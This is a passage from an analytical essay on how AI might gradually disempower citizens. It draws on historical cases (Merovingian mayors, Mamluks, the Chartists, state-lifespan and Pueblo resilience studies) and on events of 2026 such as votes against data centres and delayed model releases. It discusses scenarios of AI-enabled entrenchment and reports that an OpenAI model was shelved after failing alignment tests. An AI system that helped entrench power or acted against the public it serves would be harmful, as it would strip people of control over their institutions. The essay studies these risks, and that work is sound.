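Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − *α* is labour's share, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If *ε* is 1, the ceiling is 37.5 percent of GDP when labour's share is 60 percent, 33 percent when it is 50 percent, and 9 percent when it is 10 percent. Recent American figures are therefore far from the condition the argument requires. Governments could keep raising most of their revenue from taxes on work until labour's share had fallen much further.

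Soldiers and police are even further from being replaced, since no government can yet hold territory or keep order in a city without them. But Scheve and Stasavage point out that precise long-range weapons made mass armies less useful decades before modern AI.

### Kings and sultans who kept their titles

Several medieval rulers kept their formal authority after other people had taken over the work of ruling. The best known are the last Merovingians, kings of the Franks in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany. An official called the mayor of the palace managed the royal household. After King Dagobert I died in 639, several kings came to the throne as children, and the mayors took charge of royal estates, appointments and armies. By the 720s the mayor Charles Martel was leading the kingdom's wars and rewarding followers with land. When the king died in 737, Charles ruled for four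 years without replacing him.

His son Pippin asked the pope whether a man without power should be called king. The pope took Pippin's side, and in 751 Pippin deposed Childeric III, sent him to a monastery and took the crown. Einhard, a courtier of Pippin's son Charlemagne, later described the last Merovingians as long-haired figures who travelled by ox cart and gave ambassadors the answers others had taught them.

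Einhard wrote for the Carolingians, who had replaced the Merovingian kings, so he had reason to exaggerate how weak those kings had been. Childebert III, who reigned from 694 to 711, still gave judgments in court against the family of the mayor of the palace. The Merovingians lost power unevenly over the course of a century, and they kept the royal title after most of that power was gone.

The Ayyubids, the dynasty that Saladin founded in Egypt, fell much faster. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub distrusted his relatives' troops, so in the 1240s he bought large numbers of Turkic slave soldiers, called Mamluks, and trained them as an elite regiment. He died in November 1249, during a French invasion. The Mamluks helped defeat the French, but al-Salih's son Turanshah began giving the best posts to his own followers, and in May 1250 they killed him. Their commanders kept a child from the dynasty as joint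 sultan for a few years, and Mamluks then ruled openly until 1517.

In both cases, the people who did the work could act together, and the ruler had no one to replace them with. The mayors also controlled the rewards that kept followers loyal. These conditions suggest that when a government delegates work to AI, it matters whether the government could switch to another supplier, whether officials could still do the job, and who controls the money and appointments.

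Delegating power doesn't always end a dynasty. Ottoman sultans also relied on slave soldiers and powerful ministers. The soldiers overthrew several sultans, but the dynasty lasted for about six centuries. The Merovingians and Ayyubids alone can't show how often delegation ends a dynasty, because both are already known to have lost power.

The comparison with AI is also limited because the new rulers were people. Pippin wanted a crown for his family, and the Mamluks wanted to keep their posts. An AI system might have no such ambition, in which case power would pass to whoever gave it instructions. The mayors and Mamluks also still needed peasants to feed them, so the change of rulers did not make the population less useful. The people who lost power were monarchs, whose subjects had little say either before or after.

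Evidence about ordinary people's rights is more encouraging. France stopped conscripting young men in 2001 and Germany in 2011, and neither took away their votes. Hemel notes that the top American income tax rate stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War. Pensioners no longer work or fight, yet they vote in large numbers and governments take care not to offend them.

So rights can outlast the need that helped to create them, at least for decades. But these people all live in countries where the government still depends on most adults, and pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves. It is plausible that rights would fade if a democracy stopped needing nearly everyone at once, but no modern democracy has yet been in that position.

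### Taxing AI

Irwin and colleagues want researchers to prepare a token tax before governments lose their reason to look after people. A token is a word or piece of a word that an AI model reads or writes, and companies already charge for using their models by the token. The tax would add a percentage to that price. At 10 percent, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

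The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would get a share. To stop companies from under-reporting, data centre operators would independently check the number of tokens. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway uses standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model had produced its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods don't work reliably yet, and that a company running a model on its own machines could escape the tax.

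Irwin and colleagues would exempt small companies from their token tax and delay it until AI profits were very large, to avoid discouraging new companies. They suggest that countries act together because the United States has threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services and might do so again. Some people would prefer to tax computation. Irwin and colleagues reply that if a company used half the computation to produce the same number of tokens, its computation tax would halve but its token tax would stay the same. However, their tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall if the company passed the saving on to customers.

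A larger problem is that the proposed token tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid distorting investment. A law firm that replaced its junior staff with AI would not pay it. The tax could raise money, but it would do little to slow the replacement of workers.

A token tax would not make governments depend on people again. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state becomes the main distributor of wealth from AI, it gains economic power over its citizens while they lose economic power over the state. The tax could pay for schools and pensions and still make a country more like an oil monarchy.

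One response is to give the money directly to citizens. In *Oil to Cash* (2015), Todd Moss and colleagues proposed that governments do this with oil revenue and then tax some of it back, so that people would notice how officials spent it. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but it has no income tax. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore it in full, but the legislature repeatedly approved less.

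## Whether societies lose resilience before they fail

Early signs of weakening institutions would be useful, because citizens would have to win a dividend or a token tax while their governments still needed them. Researchers have looked for such signs in past societies, using the lifespans of hundreds of states, tree rings in old building timber and a database of historical crises.

### Triggers and fragility

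A trigger is the shock that comes immediately before a failure, such as a drought, a coup or an invasion. How much harm it does depends on the society's resilience, its ability to absorb shocks. For example, if a tax office has no spare staff, a power cut that closes it for a day can trigger a backlog that takes six months to clear.

Triggers of collapse are much easier to find in the historical record than fragility. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, argue that researchers should pay equal attention to what enables a state to survive such triggers. One way is to compare a fatal shock with earlier ones the same society survived, as Tainter did with the invasions of Rome. Another is to ask whether states become more likely to fail as they age.

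### Whether old states are at greater risk

The hazard rate is the probability that a state that still exists will end within the next year. Suppose it is always 0.5 percent. The share of states still standing after *t* years is then

$$S(t) = e^{-0.005t}$$

which is 61 percent after one century and 37 percent after two. States last 200 years on average, because 1 divided by 0.005 is 200. But a state that has already lasted 300 years can also expect another 200 on average, since its yearly risk is the same as a new state's.

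Ageing, in the statistical sense, means that the yearly risk of death or failure rises over time. A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

Scheffer's team studied the lifespans of 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, and of 291 states and other political units in the Seshat databank. They tested several risk curves, and the best fit was a risk of ending that rose for about two centuries and then stayed roughly constant. They report in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* that the risk still rose with age when they left out dynasties, which often end in succession disputes. The title of *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), on the website Resilience, is misleading because 200 years is roughly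 the age at which the risk stops rising.

The team suggests several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing inequality and complexity, and conflict between elites. Lifespans can't show which of these is responsible, since anything that builds up over two centuries would produce a similar curve. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated farming states in which competition for elite positions grew with the population, as in structural-demographic theory. The first states lasted about 500 years, but later ones only about 200 because they started with more people. The later lifespans match the two-century timescale, though Bennett had built elite competition into the simulation as a cause of collapse. Only 30 percent of his simulated states collapsed from within, and neighbours annexed the rest.

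The biggest limitation is how the study defines the end of a state. Luke Kemp, who compiled the list of 324 states, used the dates when historians broadly agree that a state's form, function or sovereignty changed significantly (*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, 2024). Rome's change from a republic to an empire could count as an end, and so could a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne, though neither is a collapse in Tainter's sense. Kemp also excluded 30 cases, including the Maya, the Indus Valley and Rapa Nui, because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states. The study therefore mostly measures how long regimes lasted, and the risk of losing a regime can rise without the risk of collapse rising too.

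### Bad luck and missing records

Anders Sandberg asked in a 2023 book chapter whether societies collapse because they age or just through bad luck. According to Sivadas, in *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, Sandberg found that lifespans in several datasets fit a constant risk of collapse, and concluded that civilisations don't age. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, reached the same conclusion from 87 civilisations and put the yearly risk at 0.35 percent, which implies an average lifespan of about 286 years.

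Harper's result is not strong evidence against ageing. He counted survivors at intervals of about a century, so his curve has only two or three points in the period when Scheffer's team found the risk rising. Samuel Arbesman earlier found a constant risk among 42 empires, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate rise.

A better objection to the ageing result is that short-lived states may be missing from the data. A state that fell after ten years left few buildings or documents, and historians may classify it as a revolt. Seshat mostly samples the past once a century, so it can miss a state that rose and fell in between. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, therefore assumed that the risk was constant but that longer-lived states were more likely to appear in the data. The number of recorded states with a lifespan of *t* years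 is then proportional to

$$e^{-\lambda_s t}\,\left(1 - e^{-\lambda_p t}\right)$$

where *λ<sub>s</sub>* is the constant yearly risk and *λ<sub>p</sub>* sets how quickly the chance of leaving a record grows. The table uses invented values of 0.005 and 0.01.

| Age in years | Chance that a state ending at this age is in the data | Real yearly risk | Yearly risk among recorded states |
|---|---|---|---|
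| 25 | 22% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.5% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 86% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.48% |

In Wand's model, the real risk never changes, but the risk among recorded states triples between the ages of 25 and 200 and then nearly levels off. This closely matches the pattern that Scheffer's team interpreted as ageing. Wand's model fit Kemp's data almost exactly as well as the team's model did, and fit the Seshat data only slightly less well, but he doesn't claim to have refuted them.

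More complete records of short-lived states would help settle the matter. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in modern Africa, found that in some countries the risk was high at first, then flat, and then rose again. The high early risk is the opposite of the pattern in the premodern data, where the early period was safe. But a change of political system in a modern country differs from the end of a premodern state, so the comparison is only suggestive.

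It therefore remains unclear whether states age. Even if they don't, they might still weaken before they fail. A state could become fragile at age 30, recover, and become fragile again at 250. If states became fragile at random ages, the average risk would be the same at every age, yet each state would have lost resilience before it fell. Researchers have to follow particular societies year by year to detect that loss.

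### Slow recovery from small shocks

A society that is losing resilience may take longer to recover from small shocks, well before a large one brings it down. Scientists call this critical slowing down and have also found it in ecosystems, the climate and the human body. They often compare it to a ball in a bowl. After a nudge, the ball soon rolls back to the bottom of a steep bowl, but in a shallow bowl it returns slowly and is more likely to go over the edge.

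Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used a simple model of public attitudes to show how this could work:

$$A_t = \tanh(P + cA_{t-1} + \sigma\xi_t)$$

*A* is the average attitude to change, from −1 (everyone is content) to 1 (everyone wants change). *P* is how serious people think their problems are, *c* is the pressure to agree with others, and *σξ<sub>t</sub>* is random shocks such as bad harvests. The function tanh keeps *A* between −1 and 1.

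In this model, a small disturbance shrinks each year to about *c*(1 − *A*²) times its previous size. The following figures assume that *c* is 2.

| Seriousness of problems (*P*) | Average attitude (*A*) | Share of a disturbance left after one year | Years until less than 4% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | −0.95 | 20% | 2 |
| 0.50 | −0.80 | 72% | 10 |
| 0.533 | −0.71 | 100% | It doesn't fade |

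When the average attitude *A* is −0.80, unrest after a bad harvest takes five times as long to die down as it did when *A* was −0.95. A ruler might still see little to worry about, because 90 percent of people are content. But if *P* rises just past 0.533, nearly everyone soon wants change.

Slow recovery from shocks makes each year's figures more like the previous year's, a similarity statisticians call autocorrelation. It also makes fluctuations larger, because new shocks arrive before people have recovered from old ones. Researchers can look for both patterns in a long record without knowing what each shock was.

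Scheffer and colleagues looked for signs of declining resilience among the Pueblo peoples, who farmed maize in what is now the southwestern United States. Nobody recorded these people's attitudes, but tree rings show when they cut timber for their buildings and what the weather was like. Between about 500 and 1300, building grew and then dwindled several times. Each time it dwindled, communities broke up and people changed how they built and made pottery.

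The researchers removed the long-term trend from the years before each of five declines, then measured autocorrelation and the size of the fluctuations over a moving window, usually of 60 years. Both rose before four of the five declines. To check whether this could be chance, they generated 1,000 random series for each period with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations as the real one. They estimated the probability of getting rises in autocorrelation like these by chance at about 0.4 percent.

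An alternative explanation is that people had come to cut as many trees each year as they had the year before, out of habit. That would have increased autocorrelation but probably not the size of the fluctuations. Scheffer and colleagues think it more likely that villages had grown too big. Farmers had to walk farther to their fields, nearby resources ran low and inequality rose. Other archaeologists have found signs of increasing violence towards the end of three of the periods.

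Bad weather alone doesn't explain the declines, because people had endured equally bad maize years earlier in the same periods. Construction in the region also began to decline before the drought of the mid-1100s. This supports Tainter's argument about Chaco, which broke up during that drought, because it suggests the region was already in trouble.

The exception was the most dramatic change, when the last farmers left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s during a severe climatic downturn. The tree-cutting record contains no clear warning beforehand, but the record for those final decades is short, so random variation could have hidden one. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure mainly to the climate and to pressure from outside.

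The signs might also give false alarms. The researchers examined only periods that they already knew had ended in a decline, so they can't say how often the same signs appear without one. The signs also may not reveal how much harm to expect. Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016), in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, found that variation in settlement size increased before both a violent breakdown at Mesa Verde and a peaceful change among the Zuni.

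### Why crises are hard to predict

A government that knew a crisis was coming would still not know what kind to prepare for. Hoyer and colleagues compared 168 past crises and found that the outcomes varied widely and that one outcome did not help predict another. In the 2024 preprint of this work, they also report that a society's size, religion and administration, and the date of its crisis, did little to predict what happened to it.

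*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) gives more detail from the preprint. The researchers identified 250 crises and excluded those with too little data. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some ended within a year and others lasted more than 200. About half involved a civil war, and only about 5 percent ended in some kind of collapse. Crises in the second half of a state's life were slightly more severe, which is at most weak support for the idea that states age.

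Turchin, who is on Hoyer's team, had given much grimmer figures in *End Times*, based on about 100 crises. Three-quarters led to revolution, civil war or both, and 60 percent ended in the death of the state.

Some of the gap comes from counting different things. Turchin's state deaths included conquest by a neighbour, which often isn't a collapse, and his three-quarters figure included revolutions without a civil war. The choice of cases probably matters too, because historians have written most about famous disasters and a small sample can easily contain too many of them. Hoyer and colleagues built their larger database partly to avoid this, and it includes crises that could have become much worse but didn't.

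Better sampling is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Suppose all 100 of Turchin's crises were among the later 168, and 75 of them involved civil war. If half of the 168 (84) involved civil war, only 9 of the 68 added cases could have. That seems too few, so the change in definitions must account for much of the gap.

Neither sample includes untroubled periods for comparison, so the percentages show what happened to societies already under serious strain, but not how likely a society was to come under such strain.

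### Signs of fragility in institutions that use AI

None of this gives a probability of collapse under AI. Scheffer's team left out modern states partly because they work so differently from older ones, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). In their BBC article, the researchers suggest that the results may still be relevant to today's powers. But if their curve applied to the United States, which declared independence in 1776, its risk of collapse would have stopped rising about fifty years ago, which makes the curve a strange basis for a forecast about AI.

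The Pueblo study does give some reason to watch how quickly institutions recover from small failures. Suppose an office can close 100 cases a year and a computer failure leaves it 20 cases behind. The office catches up in one year if 80 new cases arrive each year, but needs ten years if 98 arrive. The slow recovery would show how little spare capacity the office had, even if it had been keeping up until then.

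Backlogs are the easiest sign to track. American federal courts already publish how many cases are pending and how long they take, and Britain's Ministry of Justice does the same for criminal courts in England and Wales. But an office can shorten its backlog by making it harder to apply, or by relying on AI that it can't work without, which would make the office more fragile even as its figures improved.

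Managers would therefore also need to record how long their offices take to recover from breakdowns. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer failures to regulators, but it doesn't cover courts or benefits agencies. No one seems to publish regular figures on how well public offices can work without AI. The colonoscopy studies measured something similar for doctors, but only as one-off research. Yearly tests on a sample of cases would provide such figures for public offices.

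These measures would work best if fragility built up slowly. But if many offices depended on one AI supplier that suddenly went bankrupt, they could all stop at once without slowing down first. Scheffer and colleagues needed decades of yearly figures, but a court that counted its filings every week would have 60 observations in little more than a year.

Backlogs, recovery times and tests without AI all measure capacity, so an efficient office that ignored the public would do well on them. To track public control, researchers could measure how long an office takes to change its practice after a court or tribunal rules against it. In the Robodebt case, the change took more than two years. If such delays grew longer across many offices, the public would be losing control of them.

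## How some societies reformed in time, and whether resistance to AI could work the same way

Warning signs help only if people with power act on them. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) studies four societies in which unrest had already turned violent but did not grow into civil war or collapse. If governments and companies can change direction under similar pressure today, people may be able to stop gradual disempowerment before it is complete.

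### Four crises that stopped short

The four cases come from the 168 past crises that Hoyer's team had compared. The researchers scored each crisis by counting how many of 15 destructive outcomes it involved. They then chose four crises that had mild outcomes even though social pressure had been building and violence had begun.

Rome is the earliest case. In 494 BCE a large group of plebeians, or ordinary Romans, walked out of the city and occupied a nearby hill. The patricians, a small group of hereditary families, held the high offices and much of the best land. Creditors could take debtors into bondage, and plebeians fell into debt partly because military service kept them from their farms. Over the next two centuries the patricians gave way in stages. They accepted tribunes who spoke for the plebeians, cancelled debts, abolished debt bondage and handed out land. In 287 BCE the plebeian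 assembly gained the power to make law.

Russia's crisis came after its defeat in the Crimean War. Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, but to win over the nobles he made the serfs pay for their release. Peasants' total payments hardly changed, and many ended up with less or worse land. Revolutionaries killed Alexander in 1881, and another revolution ended the dynasty in 1917. Hoyer and colleagues concede that the reforms arguably delayed this crisis more than they averted it.

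In the United States, striking coal miners fought the Colorado state militia in 1913 and 1914. Afterwards, John D. Rockefeller Jr., one of the mine owners, began to support talks with elected workers' representatives. Henry Ford doubled his factory workers' pay in 1914, though he opposed unions all his life. In the 1930s the federal government introduced old-age pensions and protected the right to bargain collectively.

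### The Chartists

England is the most useful case for a comparison with AI, because a mass movement there demanded a say in government and Parliament refused. The Reform Act of 1832 had given the vote to more property owners, but about five in six men still could not vote. According to UK Parliament's *The Chartist movement*, two self-educated radicals, William Lovett and Francis Place, drew up a People's Charter in 1838. Its demands were a vote for every man, secret ballots, yearly elections, constituencies of equal size, pay for members of Parliament, and an end to the rule that members had to own property.

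The Chartists presented their first petition in 1839, with 1,280,958 signatures. Parliament rejected it, and at least 22 Chartists died in an armed rising at Newport in Wales, according to UK Parliament.

The second Chartist petition, in 1842, had 3,315,752 signatures on six miles of paper. About a third of British adults had signed it (Barwell, 2018, *The 1842 Chartist Petition*). The House of Commons voted 287 to 49 against hearing the petitioners. Most members were wealthy landowners, and the Charter would have let working men compete for their seats. Some thought the poor too uneducated to vote, and the government feared that giving in would reward strikes and riots. The historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay told the House that universal suffrage was incompatible with civilisation.

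A general strike followed that summer. It stopped some wage cuts, but the authorities suppressed it and arrested more than 1,500 people in north-west England alone. Feargus O'Connor, the movement's best-known leader, said that "a million of petitions would not dislodge a single troop of dragoons".

O'Connor claimed that the third Chartist petition, in 1848, had 5.75 million signatures. UK Parliament's *1842 and 1848 Chartist Petitions* records that a Commons committee counted just under 2 million. Troops stood ready, but the expected unrest never came, and Parliament again refused the petitioners' demands. Within a few years the movement had faded.

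Reform Acts in 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to many more working men, and by 1918 Parliament had granted every demand in the Charter except yearly elections. Hoyer and colleagues, who date the crisis from 1819 to 1838, write that Parliament largely carried out the Charter's reforms and that all men had the vote by 1867. This gives Parliament far too much credit, because many men could not vote until 1918, eighty years after the Charter.

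Researchers disagree about how much the fear of revolution drove reform. Aidt, Leon and colleagues conclude in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution led rulers to reform pre-emptively, in Britain in 1832 and elsewhere. Toke Aidt and Raphael Franck studied a Commons vote of March 1831 in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* and found that peaceful campaigning and mass support also played an important part.

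Investors demand higher interest on government bonds when they fear political trouble. In *How Did Britain Democratize?*, Dasgupta and Ziblatt (2015) found that the interest on British bonds rose before the Reform Acts and fell after them. It also fell after the government put down Chartist agitation, so repression reassured investors as well.

The Chartists' cause could survive decades of refusal because employers and the army needed British workers as much in 1867 as in 1838. A movement against AI might not have that long, since its members could become less useful while they waited.

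### Conditions behind the reforms

Hoyer and colleagues look for conditions that the four societies shared. The three that matter most here are elites who accepted losses, somewhere for surplus people to go, and foreign enemies who made rulers depend on the population's willing cooperation.

| Society | What elites gave up | Outlet for people | Outside threat | How long the calm lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
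| Rome, 494–287 BCE | Debt bondage and their hold on power | Colonies on conquered land | War in almost every decade | About 150 years |
| England, 1819–38 | Some control of Parliament | Emigration by millions | No serious threat of invasion | No revolution since |
| Russia, 1855–81 | Their serfs, often unwillingly | No comparable outlet | Defeat in the Crimean War | About 50 years |
| United States, 1914–39 | Some profits, through wages and taxes | None; Congress restricted immigration | First World War | Until the 1970s, by the researchers' reckoning |

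Only Rome clearly had all three. Emigration can't explain much by itself, because a larger share of people left Ireland than England, yet Ireland had more unrest. An empire wasn't enough either, since France and Spain had colonies and still went through revolutions in the same period. The researchers therefore give most weight to elites who foresaw trouble and made concessions. *When Collapse Wasn’t Inevitable*, a summary from the Complexity Science Hub, where several of the researchers work, adds that the reforms addressed several grievances at once and that the state had the means to sustain them.

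The sample is too small and too carefully chosen to prove this. All four societies avoided the worst, so the study can't show how often rulers made concessions and still faced civil war. Hoyer and colleagues mention two failed attempts, by French kings who lowered grain prices and by Qing officials who let more candidates pass examinations without creating more posts. They call these measures stopgaps, but that is easier to judge once they have failed. They also acknowledge that the four societies may have been under less pressure. Rome and England, for instance, had fairly healthy public finances.

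How long the calm lasted depends on how calm is defined. American riots peaked in the late 1960s, when by this account the reforms were still working. In Rome, conflict over land and debt returned, and a century of intermittent civil war followed after senators killed the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BCE.

The study's most convincing point is that reform works best early, while the state has money and elites can still cooperate, but that this is also when elites are gaining most from the existing arrangements. The owners of successful AI companies are in that position now.

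### Reform, entrenchment or breakdown

*State Crisis Theory* (Hartley, 2024) brings together explanations of state crises from five research fields and sorts the endings into four kinds. In reform, fairly peaceful change resolves the crisis. In entrenchment, elites strengthen the state and resist change. Breakdown means long and violent conflict, and collapse means the state stops functioning and much of the population disappears.

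Many of the theories Hartley reviews link the outcome to how open a state's institutions are. Open states can reform in time and closed states can enforce obedience, but states in between find both difficult, so they are the most likely to break down. Divided elites also make breakdown more likely, while united elites make entrenchment more likely. Hartley collected these ideas for others to test and doesn't claim that the evidence already supports them.

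Unity helps elites carry out whatever they have agreed on, which is why it favours entrenchment here even though cooperation among elites produced reform in *Crises Averted*. The outcome for everyone else depends on whether the public can influence that agreement.

Hartley also distinguishes crises of scarcity, such as those after a drought, from crises that occur while a society is getting richer. New technology, new elites and rising inequality typically cause the second kind, and a crisis over AI would probably be of that kind. According to the theories he reviews, such crises don't generally end in collapse, but they can end in entrenchment, as Egypt's uprisings of 1977 and 2011 both did. Entrenchment is also the outcome closest to gradual disempowerment, because the state keeps working while the people lose their influence over it.

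### Jedlička's case for resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in August 2026 that writers on gradual AI risk leave out most of the forces that would counteract it. He says the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, such as when automation enriches companies, which then lobby for more automation. He wants them to include feedback that slows the process, such as when automation angers workers, who then strike or vote for limits on it.

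Jedlička starts from the idea that people act on how they interpret events, so a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for losing their jobs may turn against it even if bad management was the real cause, and their anger can grow into an organised movement. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to AI. Like Turchin, he expects displaced professionals to organise better than earlier displaced workers did. Hollywood's writers, for instance, went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI.

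He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries differ so much. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's ruling party keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. AI could therefore spread at different speeds and meet different kinds of opposition.

Jedlička's main historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. Neither stopped mechanisation, and Jedlička says the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

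The Swing Riots had a larger indirect effect, which helps his argument more than the machine-breaking does. They broke out shortly before the 1831 election, and places close to the riots elected more supporters of parliamentary reform. The Reform Act followed a year later. The riots had helped to change who could vote, although farm workers themselves still couldn't.

His most original idea is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve itself so fast that society changes beyond recognition. A social singularity would be a sudden break in society that happens earlier, because people expect the technological one. The reaction would have to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests alone would not qualify. People frightened by a prediction of runaway AI could then prevent it, making the prediction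 false.

Jedlička puts no probability on any of this, and he accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen those in charge. Still, expectation could matter a great deal, because it could lead people to act before AI has replaced them, while strikes and elections still give them leverage.

### The reply from Kulveit and colleagues

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They think people might notice and still fail, partly because companies would lobby against any limits. Jedlička is therefore a little unfair to suggest that the scenarios treat people as onlookers.

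The first difficulty is leverage. Rome lost soldiers and farmers when the plebeians walked out, but an employer that can hand the work to AI loses much less when a union strikes.

The second difficulty is force. O'Connor's dragoons might have changed sides. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could replace soldiers who might refuse orders, and could also help a government predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

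A third difficulty is competition between countries. A country that gave up some of AI's benefits to keep its people in control could fall behind one that didn't, and the countries with the strongest economies might then be those whose people had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless countries agree on them. Rivalry with foreign enemies, one of the conditions for reform in *Crises Averted*, once gave rulers a reason to keep their people loyal, but with capable AI it could give them a reason to replace those people with AI.

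These arguments are strongest for a future in which AI does most of the work. For now, governments still need taxpayers and employers still need staff, so resistance should have some effect. The events of 2026 are an early test. An institution corrects course if it changes how it deals with a harm and the change lasts after attention fades. It is only reacting if it takes a step that it can soon drop or that others can easily get around.

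### Voters and data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count. They voted against data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

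Local government was correcting course here. Residents saw a drawback and voted to restrict building, even though the industry had far more money. But they could only decide where buildings went, not what AI does in offices or ministries. A company that can't build in one town can also try the next, which is the competition problem on a small scale.

The midterm elections on the same day gave Democrats both houses of Congress. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI decided few races, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring AI safety did well. This result is evidence against the idea that companies can buy the policies they want, though one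 election can't settle the question.

At the national level, this is still only a reaction. The new Congress doesn't take over until January 2027, and any law it passes would normally need President Trump's signature.

### Schools and regulators

In September 2026 New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The districts had little evidence to guide them. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use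 helped consistently.

The bans are therefore a reaction to a plausible worry. They could become a correction if the districts compared what students learned with and without AI and changed the rules based on the results. Banning AI before that evidence is available may still be sensible, since a district can lift a ban more easily than it can go back and teach a whole year group a skill they never learned.

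The American government also intervened directly. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) contrasts this with an executive order that had called government access to new models voluntary.

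Officials could evidently still overrule a leading AI company, but the public could not check their reasons. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The intervention looks like a reaction, because the models were back within three weeks and the tests were secret. It also shows why government control of AI is not the same as control by the public.

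The European Union has gone further towards a lasting correction. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers since August 2026. These powers rest on a published law that legislators can change, though the law will correct little unless the Commission enforces it. The contrast with Washington supports Jedlička's point about differences between countries.

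### Companies that delayed their models

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The company did correct a mistake here, since managers gave up a product over a fault found in testing. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

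Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company was therefore slowing down because of what it expected, which is a small-scale example of Jedlička's idea.

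But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay is a reaction for now, and would become a correction only if Anthropic kept to safety conditions that could hold up training for as long as necessary. The companies also chose these delays themselves, so the public has no way to extend them.

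Competition has not obviously hurt Anthropic so far. Four days after the announcement, its shares stood about 45 percent above their offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). But investors can easily forgive a six-week pause. A year-long pause while rivals carried on would be a much better test of whether a company can hold back without serious harm to its business.

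## How AI differs from the causes of past collapses

No earlier society had machines that could do an official's job, so anyone who uses history to predict how AI will affect institutions has to decide which parts of that history still apply. One option is to use the frequency of collapse, and assume that our society's chance of failing is similar to the share of past societies that failed. The other is to use a mechanism, a cause that operates whenever certain conditions hold.

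### Frequencies and mechanisms

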